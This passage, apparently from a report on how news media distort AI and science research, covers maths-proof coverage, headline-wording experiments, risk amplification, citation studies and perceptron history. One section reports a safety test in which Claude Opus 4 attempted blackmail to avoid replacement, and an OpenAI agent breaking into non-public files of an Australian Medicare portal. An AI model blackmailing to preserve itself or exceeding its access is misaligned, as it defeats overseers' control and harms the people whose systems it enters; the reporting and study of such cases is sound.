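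Maier's article is more informative than its title. He describes what independent checkers had confirmed and dates his account to the morning of 22 November, though most of a day had already passed since the certification.

Reports can go wrong partly because mathematicians want more than a correct proof. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press that he did not understand the proof yet and still had to "do the work". Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, said the journey to real understanding would be "long and difficult". A reporter could easily mistake such statements for doubts about whether the proof is correct. The agency's story also reports Kontorovich as saying that Claude had followed the code and said the proof was true, which makes it sound as if the AI had checked its own work. Sutherland used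 Claude to run his checks, but the checking programs produced the results.

The prize caused similar confusion. In early December, the *Math* page of the aggregator AIAIAI.FYI listed a story headlined "Clay Institute unsure who gets $1 million if Alpöge and Claude proved Riemann hypothesis". Just below it, an earlier item on the same subject included the words "after Alpöge solves it". Bridson was unsure who should receive the money because the institute's rules predate AI, but the word "if" in the later headline made the proof itself sound uncertain.

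Reporters can hedge without hinting that someone is exaggerating. When OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how hard some computing problems are, AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that AI "may now have shown it to be wrong". The word "may" marks the result as uncertain, whereas "claims" would cast doubt on the companies announcing it.

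### Which Poincaré conjecture?

OpenAI's papers of 4 December disproved a conjecture whose name is easily confused with that of the original Poincaré conjecture. A loop drawn on an ordinary sphere can always shrink to a point without leaving the surface, but a loop around the hole of a doughnut cannot. In 1904, Henri Poincaré asked whether a finite three-dimensional space without edges must be a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Mathematicians later asked similar questions in other dimensions, and had answered all but one of them before OpenAI's papers appeared.

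There are two versions in four dimensions. In the topological version, two spaces count as the same if one can be matched with the other continuously, without tearing or gluing. The smooth version also requires the matching to have no corners or creases, so that calculus works in both directions. An "exotic" sphere is the same as the ordinary sphere in the topological version but not in the smooth one.

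| Question | Answer | Who settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Three dimensions | True | Grigori Perelman, 2002–2003 |
| Four dimensions, topological | True | Michael Freedman, 1982 |
| Four dimensions, smooth | False | OpenAI, 2026 |
| Five or more dimensions, topological | True | Stephen Smale, 1961 |

Leaving out a word can therefore change the result. *OpenAI公布AI证伪庞加莱猜想论文* (Li, 2026), the headline of an item in China's Yangcheng Evening News, means "OpenAI publishes papers in which AI disproves the Poincaré conjecture". It doesn't mention four dimensions or smoothness, and the short text below it calls the conjecture a hundred-year-old problem. A reader would naturally think of the famous conjecture and conclude that Perelman's proof was wrong, when in fact it still stands.

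*王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan, keeps "four-dimensional" in its headline but drops "smooth". Read strictly, the headline credits OpenAI with "conquering" a conjecture that Freedman had proved 44 years earlier. The article itself is much better, because it separates the new result from Perelman's and Freedman's and explains what the computer had checked.

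Other coverage understated the result. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its AI Disproved the Smooth 4D Poincaré Conjecture*, reported on 5 December that the formal proof "was never actually run". The same day, GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) cited a public build report showing that Lean had accepted the central theorem, and Xinzhiyuan reported that the proof had compiled. Faisal may have relied on the "unchecked" label in OpenAI's files, but that label meant that the company had not reviewed the proof, not that nobody had run it.

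OpenAI gave two proofs that the smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is false. One uses objects called monopoles, and Lean has checked it. The other, in the lead paper, builds on work by Kim Morrison, who writes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that it has no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison was joking, at least in part, and invited people to help write one. The checked proof settles the conjecture, since a single exotic sphere disproves it. But OpenAI also states in its papers that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, which the Lean proof does not cover. A careful reporter on 5 December could have written that OpenAI had disproved the conjecture and that it claimed to have found infinitely many counterexamples.

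### Who speaks in news about AI?

Researchers have measured newspaper coverage of AI for years, but they have mostly looked at its tone and sources rather than its accuracy. In 2018 J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute in Oxford found that nearly 60% of British news articles on AI concerned the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen reports these figures in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, along with a later review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, which covered 30 studies. Most of those studies found largely positive coverage that presented AI in economic terms. The British figures predate ChatGPT and come from a time when AI coverage was much smaller.

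Vicsek and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how an article's sources relate to its tone. They coded 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. They classed sources as "invested" if they had a stake in the AI product being discussed, including university researchers describing their own systems.

| Sources in the article | Articles | Mainly about benefits | Mainly about costs |
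|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| No invested people | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The gap is large, but quoting a developer may not be what makes an article positive. A short report on a new product will probably quote the company that made it, while an article on police surveillance may have no reason to. Of the articles that quoted only developers, 21% still stressed drawbacks, and the journalists supplied that criticism themselves. The Wall Street Journal was the most positive of the three, with 58% of its articles mainly about benefits, compared with 29% in the Washington Post.

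Grand promises were rare and usually limited to a sentence or two linked to someone from the industry. Articles more often described how AI had fallen short of earlier expectations, and over half mentioned its technical limits. Much of this caution was probably responsible journalism, but it could still mislead readers about the future. ChatGPT came out five months after the sample ended, and readers of these articles would have had little warning of how quickly AI was about to improve.

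A 2025 study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit continued into the ChatGPT period. According to *Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester press release about the study, they examined the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. They found that the newspapers were fascinated with ChatGPT, but also repeatedly described AI's arrival as unavoidable and its results as uncertain, with governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over it. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

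Magalhães still criticises the journalists, arguing that they "ended up serving the interests of Big Tech" by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people calling for radical resistance. An analysis of newspaper articles can show that reporters treated AI as inevitable, but not that this helped the companies. How much space resistance deserves is a political judgement.

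### Gebru and Bender's warning

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily M. Bender, both well-known critics of the industry, published *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* in MIT Technology Review on 22 September 2026. They argue that companies had spent months promoting their models' hacking skills and mathematical breakthroughs, and that journalists had breathlessly repeated the companies' human-like descriptions of software. According to the column, experts who looked closely found that the mathematics was less novel than it seemed and that the hacking incidents mainly exposed poor security. Gebru and Bender also object to talk of "runaway" models, because it shifts responsibility from a company to its product.

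They are right about the language. "Claude-led" and "Claude chatbot claims", which both appeared after the column, are good examples. The Erdős affair also shows that a company's staff can announce old mathematics as new. There was also reason to doubt novelty that September. OpenAI had just announced a solution to a million-dollar problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and a mathematician alleged that its models had used his work without credit. Scientific American questioned whether the result was the one mathematicians cared about most, but did not argue that the solution was wrong.

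The column's account of the mathematics was already too dismissive when it appeared. In August, Anthropic had announced a paper by Claude about the zeros of the zeta function. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the nontrivial zeros have a real part of 1/2, and Claude raised this to 67.2% after trying 650 ideas that failed. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the paper seemed to provide. He also called the company's post "remarkably restrained in avoiding overhyping".

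In their column, Gebru and Bender ask whether the summer's events were civilisation-changing breakthroughs or just marketing. The Riemann proof, two months later, was good publicity for a company that had just sold shares, and it was also correct. A company's motives are a reason to check its results, but they don't show whether the results are correct. Anyone who applied the column's scepticism as a general rule would have dismissed both the Riemann proof and the exotic sphere.

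Scientific American's report on the August paper was more careful. Howlett's headline, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, corrects an exaggeration, and the article then explains what Claude had achieved. It also explains that even a figure of 100% would not prove the Riemann hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros and a small set of exceptions could make up 0% of the total. Howlett opens by saying that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. This described the paper fairly but would have been a poor forecast, because Alpöge and Claude had a proof three months later.

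## Does distorted news change what people believe and fear?

Changes in wording affect how readers understand a story, but usually only modestly, and some changes that researchers count as exaggeration make no difference to readers. It is much harder to find out whether distorted news has made people more afraid of AI, or less afraid than they should be, and nobody seems to have shown either.

### "May cause", "linked to" and "causes"

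The Cardiff coders sorted causal claims into seven levels, but readers seem to distinguish about three. Adams, Sumner and colleagues (2017), in *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines*, ran four experiments in which people judged how strongly a headline implied that one thing caused another. Fradera (2017), in *How much are readers misled by headlines*, reports that the 71 participants rated direct statements, such as "Being breastfed makes children behave better", at 75 or more out of 100. They rated versions with "linked to" or "associated with" at about 50, whatever their level of science education.

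Further experiments added "can", "may", "might" and "could". Readers took "can make" as a fairly strong claim, a step below "makes". They treated "may", "might" and "could" as interchangeable and no stronger than "associated with". Bratton and colleagues mention that a German team also merged "linked" and "associated" after pilot tests of a translated scale.

A press officer who changes "associated with" to "might cause" has therefore exaggerated by the Cardiff scale, but readers understand the two phrases in much the same way. They understand something different when "might" is removed. The Daily Mail made this kind of change in the GABA story when it dropped "could" from Cardiff's sentence about aggression, drink and drugs.

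Fradera reports that only about a fifth of the articles in the 2014 health study exaggerated by readers' standards. But Fradera also exaggerates, saying that 81% of news stories about correlational studies overstated causation. That figure applies only to stories that followed an exaggerated press release. The rate for all the stories was roughly 40%.

A news story can repeat a paper's wording exactly and still leave readers believing something the study didn't show. *Causal implicatures from correlational statements* (Gershman and Ullman, 2023) found that people tend to infer that X causes Y when they read that X "is associated with an increased risk of" Y, and that Y causes X when they read only that X "is associated with" Y. These inferences are understandable, because people seldom mention that two things go together unless they suspect a reason.

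### What a caveat does

Caveats make researchers sound less sure but don't seem to make science stories less interesting. In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) gave 164 people nine short science stories each. Some stories had no caveat, some ended with a general one about the need for more research, and some added a specific reason for caution. Half the participants rated how confident the researchers seemed, from 0 to 100. The general caveat lowered this rating by about 14 points and the specific one by about 19, which are large effects. The other half rated how interesting the stories were, and caveats changed their ratings by less than half a point. A separate group of 99 people found the stories just as easy to understand with caveats.

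The team then tried caveats that made no sense. A story about testosterone and empathy came with the "caveat" that testosterone also increased activity in the fusiform face area, a brain region, which doesn't limit the finding. These caveats still lowered perceived confidence by about 6 points. Beginning the same material with a phrase such as "In an exciting development" made no detectable difference to confidence or interest. Readers apparently responded more to the word "caveat" than to what followed it.

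That helps a press officer who has to explain a complicated limitation, but it also means an irrelevant caveat can make sound research look unreliable. The word "claims" in a headline about a computer-checked proof may have a similar effect, though nobody seems to have tested this.

With complete press releases, the caveats lowered perceived confidence by only about 5 points. Bott and colleagues also asked how confident the researchers seemed, not whether readers believed the finding. A reader can notice that a scientist is being cautious and still start taking vitamin D. Participants answered right after reading, and the effect of a caveat may fade. In the research on corrections that Bott and colleagues review, people read that gas cylinders in a closet had caused a fire, then learned that the closet was empty. Many still mentioned the cylinders when researchers asked about the cause.

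Health news can change what people do outside the laboratory. Bott and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Matthews and others, which found that more patients stopped taking cholesterol-lowering statins after media coverage of the side effects, although official medical advice was to continue. This is good evidence that coverage affects behavior, but it doesn't isolate the effect of distorted coverage, because an accurate story about side effects might also have led some patients to stop.

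### Does a mention of the brain make a claim more convincing?

In 2008 Deena Weisberg and her colleagues tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes a bad explanation seem better. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one of their examples, which concerns the finding that people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation is that they have trouble taking another person's point of view, while the bad one only repeats the finding by saying that they make more mistakes when judging what others know. The researchers added to some versions that brain scans pointed to circuits in the frontal lobes, a detail that explains nothing.

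The 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students found bad explanations more satisfying with the brain detail. The 48 experts did not, and the detail made good explanations less satisfying to them.

McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, tested whether brain images make science news more convincing. They gave 156 students invented news articles, including one claiming that television improves mathematical ability because watching it and doing arithmetic activate the same part of the brain. Students thought the reasoning made slightly more sense when an article included a brain image than when it had a bar chart or no picture. In a second experiment, articles with a brain image scored higher than those with an equally colourful map of brain activity, but the difference would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance on a standard two-sided test. In a third, 108 students read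 a real BBC article headed "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", and those who saw a brain image with it agreed more with its conclusion that scans can work as a lie detector.

The picture effect mostly disappeared when other researchers repeated the work. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) ran the third experiment ten times with 1,971 people and Weisberg's wording test five times with 797.

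| What the researchers added | Scale | Average effect, original and repeats combined | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brain image beside an article | 1 to 4 | 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Irrelevant brain wording in a bad explanation | 1 to 7 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |

In the original experiment, the image had moved agreement by 0.26 points. One reason for the weak result may be that the BBC article was already about brain scans, so a picture had little to add. Consistent with this, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues reported in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015) that irrelevant neuroscience text improved people's ratings, but adding an image had no further effect. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, also found little support for the special power of brain images.

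The wording effect has held up better, mainly for people without much training. Väth and colleagues had 430 people rate explanations online and found that brain details raised ratings most among those with the least expertise. They cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild effect in laypeople. But when Väth's team used the example about overestimating what others know in a classroom exercise with 887 biology and biochemistry students over many years, the students gave the highest ratings to the good explanation without the neuroscience.

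Academics exaggerated the persuasive effect of brain images long before anyone had replicated it. Michael and colleagues quote a medical journal article that called the images potentially "extremely misleading" and another that concluded that people are "clearly" too easily convinced. McCabe and Castel had described their own effects as small to medium.

These experiments give some reason to worry about phrases such as "impairs brain performance", which appeared in the headline of Fast Company's story about the fractions study. But participants mostly rated how satisfying an explanation was. Nobody seems to have tested whether "brain performance" in that headline made readers more worried about chatbots than "performance" alone would have.

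### How relays raise and lower a risk

The best-known attempt to connect news with public fear is the social amplification of risk, a framework that Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and others proposed in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 1988. In this framework, information about a hazard passes through "stations", such as scientists, government agencies, news outlets and groups of friends. Each station drops some details and adds its own interpretation, so the risk can end up seeming larger or smaller. People then react, for example by avoiding a product or demanding a law, and their reactions have further effects.

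The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island is a standard example of amplification. It caused no immediate deaths but hardened opposition to nuclear power across the United States. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer, is an example of the opposite, because it kills many more people but attracts little attention.

The anthropologist Steve Rayner objected that the metaphor implies a true signal, a correct level of risk that society then distorts. Arie Rip, another early critic, worried that researchers would concentrate on exaggerated fears and neglect the risks that people underrate. The framework is also very hard to test as a whole, because it doesn't predict whether alarm will rise or fall after an accident. If alarm rises, the stations amplified the risk, and if it falls, they weakened it. The chain experiments about triclosan and nuclear energy tested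 parts of the framework, but only with people passing messages in a laboratory.

Rayner's objection is especially serious for AI because researchers can't count the deaths from a catastrophe that hasn't happened and compare the total with public concern, as they can for radon. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) mentions a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of outcomes such as human extinction at 5%. Someone who thinks the right figure is near zero will see most coverage as amplification, while someone who thinks it is 30% will see the same stories as playing the danger down.

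### Do extinction stories distract people from present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that they draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they sounded alike. Participants then rated various risks.

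The table shows how existential-risk headlines changed those ratings. The last column allows for the large number of tests the researchers ran.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capacity to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capacity to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
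| AI's capacity to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| How serious immediate harms would be | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How serious immediate harms would be | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Headlines about extinction made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause it, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about anything else. Only one result, the −0.42 in the second study, suggested that the headlines distracted people from other concerns, and the larger third study didn't replicate it. People also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, though about equally serious if they happened.

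"Do not distract" in the paper's title is still a little strong for a test of five headlines and one questionnaire. The experiment is evidence against distraction in readers' minds, but it doesn't show whether distraction happens in newsrooms or parliaments. A reader can become more concerned about extinction without becoming less concerned about bias, whereas an editor has limited space on the front page and has to choose what goes there.

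The study then changed in some of the same ways as the research in earlier sections. The University of Zurich's press release, which the distribution service AlphaGalileo posted as *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, has a headline that reads as a claim about the risks themselves, but the study measured only what people thought of them. Hoes is more careful inside the release, where she says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. On social media, she wrote that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the finding but calls that phrase "totally inappropriate". The complaint is reasonable, since the experiment couldn't show whether the long-term risks were fictional.

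Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of human extinction from AI haven't produced lasting public engagement, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more. Several of them work for organisations that want the public to be more engaged with AI, so they have an interest in finding messages that work but little reason to disparage the warnings.

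### A staged blackmail and a real break-in

In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, for Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails showing that the company was about to replace it with a new system and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. Anthropic instructed it to consider the long-term consequences for its goals, and designed the scenario so that it could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. The model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails described the new system as sharing its values. When it had other options, it tended to choose milder ones, such as pleading with managers by email.

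TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". No engineer had tried to take it offline, and the affair was fictional. The article explained that the company was invented, but the headline reads as if this keeps happening at Anthropic. The BBC's headline, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", at least includes a condition. Both headlines turn a result from one contrived test into a present-tense statement about how the system behaves.

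A staged test can still reveal how a system would act, so people who dismissed the result because Anthropic had staged it went too far in the other direction. In a follow-up study in June 2025, Anthropic found similar behaviour in models from several companies and reported no evidence of it in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it stated that the situation was real (55%) than when it stated that it was in a test (6.5%). An accurate headline no longer than the BBC's might have been "AI model attempts blackmail in safety test".

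A year later there was a real incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into the Statistics Portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The public learned of it in September. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. It was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

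These stories clearly reported that the break-in had happened, giving the date, the place and the government's confirmation, but they were vaguer about what the agent had reached. The full headline of Kobie (2026), *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, uses "Medicare systems", whereas the summary refers to a data portal. Many Australians would take "Medicare systems" to include their own medical claims, and "statistics portal" would have given them a better idea of what was reached. "Non-public" is accurate but doesn't specify whether the files were about individuals.

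The delay became a large part of the story. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and texts to trace who knew what in Canberra. Another Information Age article, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, reported that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Reporting both parts of his statement avoids playing down an AI system's break-in to a government computer or suggesting more damage than he described.

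The articles distinguished tests from real events, but most of their headlines did not. "AI model turns to blackmail" and "OpenAI agent hacks" both make an AI system the subject and describe a crime in the present tense. Someone who remembers only the headlines can't tell that the first story involved a fictional engineer and the second a real portal.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think AI companies publicise frightening results because danger makes a product look powerful. Gebru and Bender made a version of this argument about the hacking stories of summer 2026. An earlier article in The Wire Science asked why the people who profit from AI lead the warnings about it. One of its answers was that talking about a hypothetical threat costs a company much less than dealing with the harm its products already do.

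The argument about cost is good, and a company can also use warnings to present itself as the responsible choice. But the article's other main claim has become much less convincing. Its writer saw no obvious path from current models to an AI that could form a hostile intent or get around every effort to contain it. The Medicare agent doesn't show hostile intent, but it did get into files closed to the public while doing an ordinary research task.

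The marketing theory also doesn't easily explain how that case became public. If frightening stories sold AI, OpenAI would have had little reason to leave the Australian government uninformed for months. A defender of the theory could reply that a clever model in a staged test is good publicity, while a break-in at a government agency is a legal problem. That may be right, but then the theory applies only to some warnings and isn't a reason to dismiss them all.

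*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026 several company leaders were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. A slowdown could cost them money, but critics can answer that rules written with the leading companies in mind may hurt smaller rivals more. The same company, or the same person, could want both time for regulation to catch up and an advantage over smaller rivals.

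*Big bang, low bar* (2024) avoids the question of motive. It replies to a Nature editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", and argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. On that view, a critic who wants to dismiss a warning because it helps a company's sales must also show that the danger is very unlikely. But the principle doesn't establish that any particular warning is accurate, and a company can overstate a danger that deserves attention.

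### What Americans thought in autumn 2026

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a September poll from the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Around half said the same about promoting innovation.

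The poll contains no evidence that exaggerated headlines caused the 64%. People could reach the same view from accurate news or from their own work. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night, and he could worry about his job without having read a misleading headline. Distortion may also have lowered the figure, if stories that play down real advances persuaded some people that there was less to worry about.

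The near tie between worries about human control and worries about jobs fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people can worry about distant and immediate dangers at the same time. But a single poll can't show what caused an opinion or whether that opinion is changing. Researchers would learn more about distortion if they also asked people whether the blackmail and the Medicare break-in had really happened, and compared the answers with their fears.

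## Does distorted news move funding and policy?

News coverage probably brings a scientific paper some extra attention from other scientists. The evidence that this attention affects funding is weaker, partly because funders have their own reviewers and reports. Only a few cases show that a distorted account of research changed what a government did. People who warn about hype often describe a single sequence in which a headline impresses officials, funding follows and a collapse comes later.

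### Does coverage reach other scientists?

A newspaper strike allowed David Phillips, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), to test whether news coverage increases citations of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to a press release (UCSD, 1991), his team compared 1979 articles that the New York Times had covered with uncovered articles of the same type in the same issue. The covered articles got more citations in each of the next ten years. Dunwoody's *Research on Reporting* puts the first-year gap at 72.8%, or 92.7% when counting only citations in five leading journals.

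During a strike in 1978, Times staff spent 12 weeks choosing and writing stories for a reduced "edition of record" that the public couldn't buy. The research papers they chose in those weeks did not collect extra citations, unlike those covered in the regular paper, which suggests that the Times was not simply picking better research.

UCSD's press release overstated the result by claiming that it "disproves" the idea that the Times merely picks studies that would have succeeded anyway. The strike covered only about a dozen issues of the weekly journal, and with so few articles the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. The design is still better than most later ones, because the strike removed the publicity without changing how journalists chose their stories.

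Scientists then distorted the result themselves. Fanelli (2012), in *Any publicity is better than none*, says that the gap of over 70% lasted ten years and that the comparison was with the papers chosen during the strike. The figure is for the first year, and the comparison was with uncovered papers from 1979. *Bridging the Divide between Science and Journalism* uses the figure to support a claim that greater awareness of a scientist's work "can equal additional funding", although Phillips's team had not studied funding.

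Fanelli's own study covers papers from another journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He reports about 63% more citations for papers that only British newspapers covered and 16% more for those that only Italian newspapers covered, a gap that could be due to chance. The 63% is probably too low. It comes from a regression coefficient of 0.63, and coefficients in this type of model are normally logarithms, so the increase would be about 88% (e^0.63 ≈ 1.88).

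Fanelli thinks publicity explains the difference, since scientists everywhere can read British newspapers. He also found that Italian scientists contributed a larger share of the citations when Italian newspapers had covered a paper. But those newspapers favoured research with Italian authors, and his model didn't adjust for nationality, so some Italian scientists may have been citing colleagues they already knew.

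To some extent, journalists choose the stronger papers to cover. According to *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025), the most-cited tenth of papers make up about 38% of the papers covered by mainstream media, 3.8 times their share of all papers. In *Does publicity in the science press drive citations?*, Antonoyiannakis (2021) compared eight ways editors highlight physics papers. The citation advantage was largest for the most closely vetted highlights, as one would expect if highlights mainly identify good papers.

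Random selection avoids this problem. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, Branch, Cȏté and colleagues (2024) had 11 scientists with large followings tweet about randomly chosen papers. They also review earlier trials. *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* reports another trial.

| Papers in the trial | Promotion | Effect on citations |
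|---|---|---|
| 130 in public health | Blog, Facebook and Twitter | No clear difference after two years |
| 694 in cardiology | Twitter, with a day of free access | 12% more, but not significant on reanalysis |
| 48 on headache | Press releases, social media, Wikipedia and more | 11% to 19% more after two years, depending on the database |
| 550 in ecology and related fields | One tweet from a well-known scientist | 7% to 12% more after three years, not significant |
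| 177 in neurosurgery | One post from the journal | 25% fewer after two years, not significant |

Another trial reported a large benefit, but an outside reanalysis found none. In Branch's experiment, tweeted papers had 3.9 times as many downloads as the other papers on the day of the tweet, but apparently few of those readers went on to cite them. The headache trial is the closest to ordinary news publicity and has the best evidence of an effect, though it is small and the result was significant in only two of the three databases.

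Coverage may also influence which subjects scientists study. In *Attention boost through media coverage?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Koppers and Lehmkuhl took papers that had received heavy news coverage and looked for similar ones published before and after. In more than half of the cases, more similar papers appeared after than before. Roughly half might show an increase by chance, so this is modest evidence, and the researchers do not claim that the coverage caused the increase.

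If funders do follow the news, they are often relying on findings that later research doesn't confirm. Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies*, found that later meta-analyses confirmed only 48.7% of 156 studies that newspapers had reported. Newspapers had published 234 articles about 35 initial studies that later research contradicted, but only four articles that reported a contradiction. These counts don't show whether any grant committee read the articles.

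### The Navy's thinking machine

On 7 July 1958 the US Navy demonstrated a computer program called the perceptron to reporters in Maryland. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, had designed it. The next day the New York Times carried an agency report that began by saying the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration, a Weather Bureau computer learned after fifty attempts to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

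Later articles have added small distortions to the episode. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes Rosenblatt as claiming that "it would be possible to build brains" that were conscious and could reproduce. The quoted words are the reporter's paraphrase, and the magazine left out "in principle", which came just before them. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* connects a second Times headline from July 1958, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", with the Mark I Perceptron, a room-sized machine with 400 light sensors that the laboratory had not yet built.

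A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. After a wrong output, the weights of the active inputs go up or down slightly. Rosenblatt proved that if any set of weights can do the task, this procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections.

For some easy tasks, no weights give a perceptron the right answers. Suppose the answer should be "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. Each input must be enough by itself, so a > t and b > t. When both are off, the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so t can't be negative. But then a + b > 2t ≥ t, so the perceptron also answers "yes" when both inputs are on, however it is trained. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed limits of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Adding a layer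 solves the problem, but researchers at the time had no good general way to train the extra weights.

Rosenblatt received his first grant before the headlines appeared. In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) records that the Office of Naval Research had supported the work in Buffalo since July 1957, a year before the demonstration. It began to support a second programme, at Cornell University, in September 1959. The publicity may have helped secure the Cornell funding.

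The press coverage lost Rosenblatt respect among scientists. He complained that the popular press had shown the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and he cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. He also attributed scientists' hostility to the lack of mathematical rigour in his early reports, and to critics judging the perceptron as a piece of engineering when he meant it as a model of the brain. He thought this last reason might be the most important.

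Rosenblatt's account puts too little blame on the Navy and himself. According to the publisher's description of *Perceptron*, a recent history from punctum books, the machine's financial supporters and inventor oversold it, as did the press. The wildest prediction in the Times came from the Navy, so even accurate reporting of it misled readers.

Support for neural networks later shrank. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran disputes the usual explanation, that Minsky and Papert had proved them a dead end. He argues that this "official" history took hold because it suited researchers in symbolic AI, who wrote explicit rules for computers to follow and were becoming the field's establishment. The Navy's headlines were already eleven years old when Minsky and Papert published their critique in 1969. Disappointed expectations may have made the critique more welcome, but a real mathematical limit and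 competition for funding from well-connected symbolic AI researchers explain the decline at least as well.

### What did the Lighthill report end?

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a report on AI by the mathematician Sir James Lighthill. He approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the brain. He opposed the work meant to connect the two, which was mostly on robots, and saw little sign that it would lead to general machine intelligence. British support for AI fell afterwards, and the report became the standard example of a field losing support after being overhyped.

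The council had its own reasons to want such a report. The two main centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, were asking for expensive American computers, according to the Royal Society (2025). Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) uses Lighthill's papers to show that the council had steered this apparently independent inquiry from the start. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, and writes that the inquiry's purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh.

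Lighthill described his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. Agar notes that Lighthill charged £491.40 for 39 days' work.

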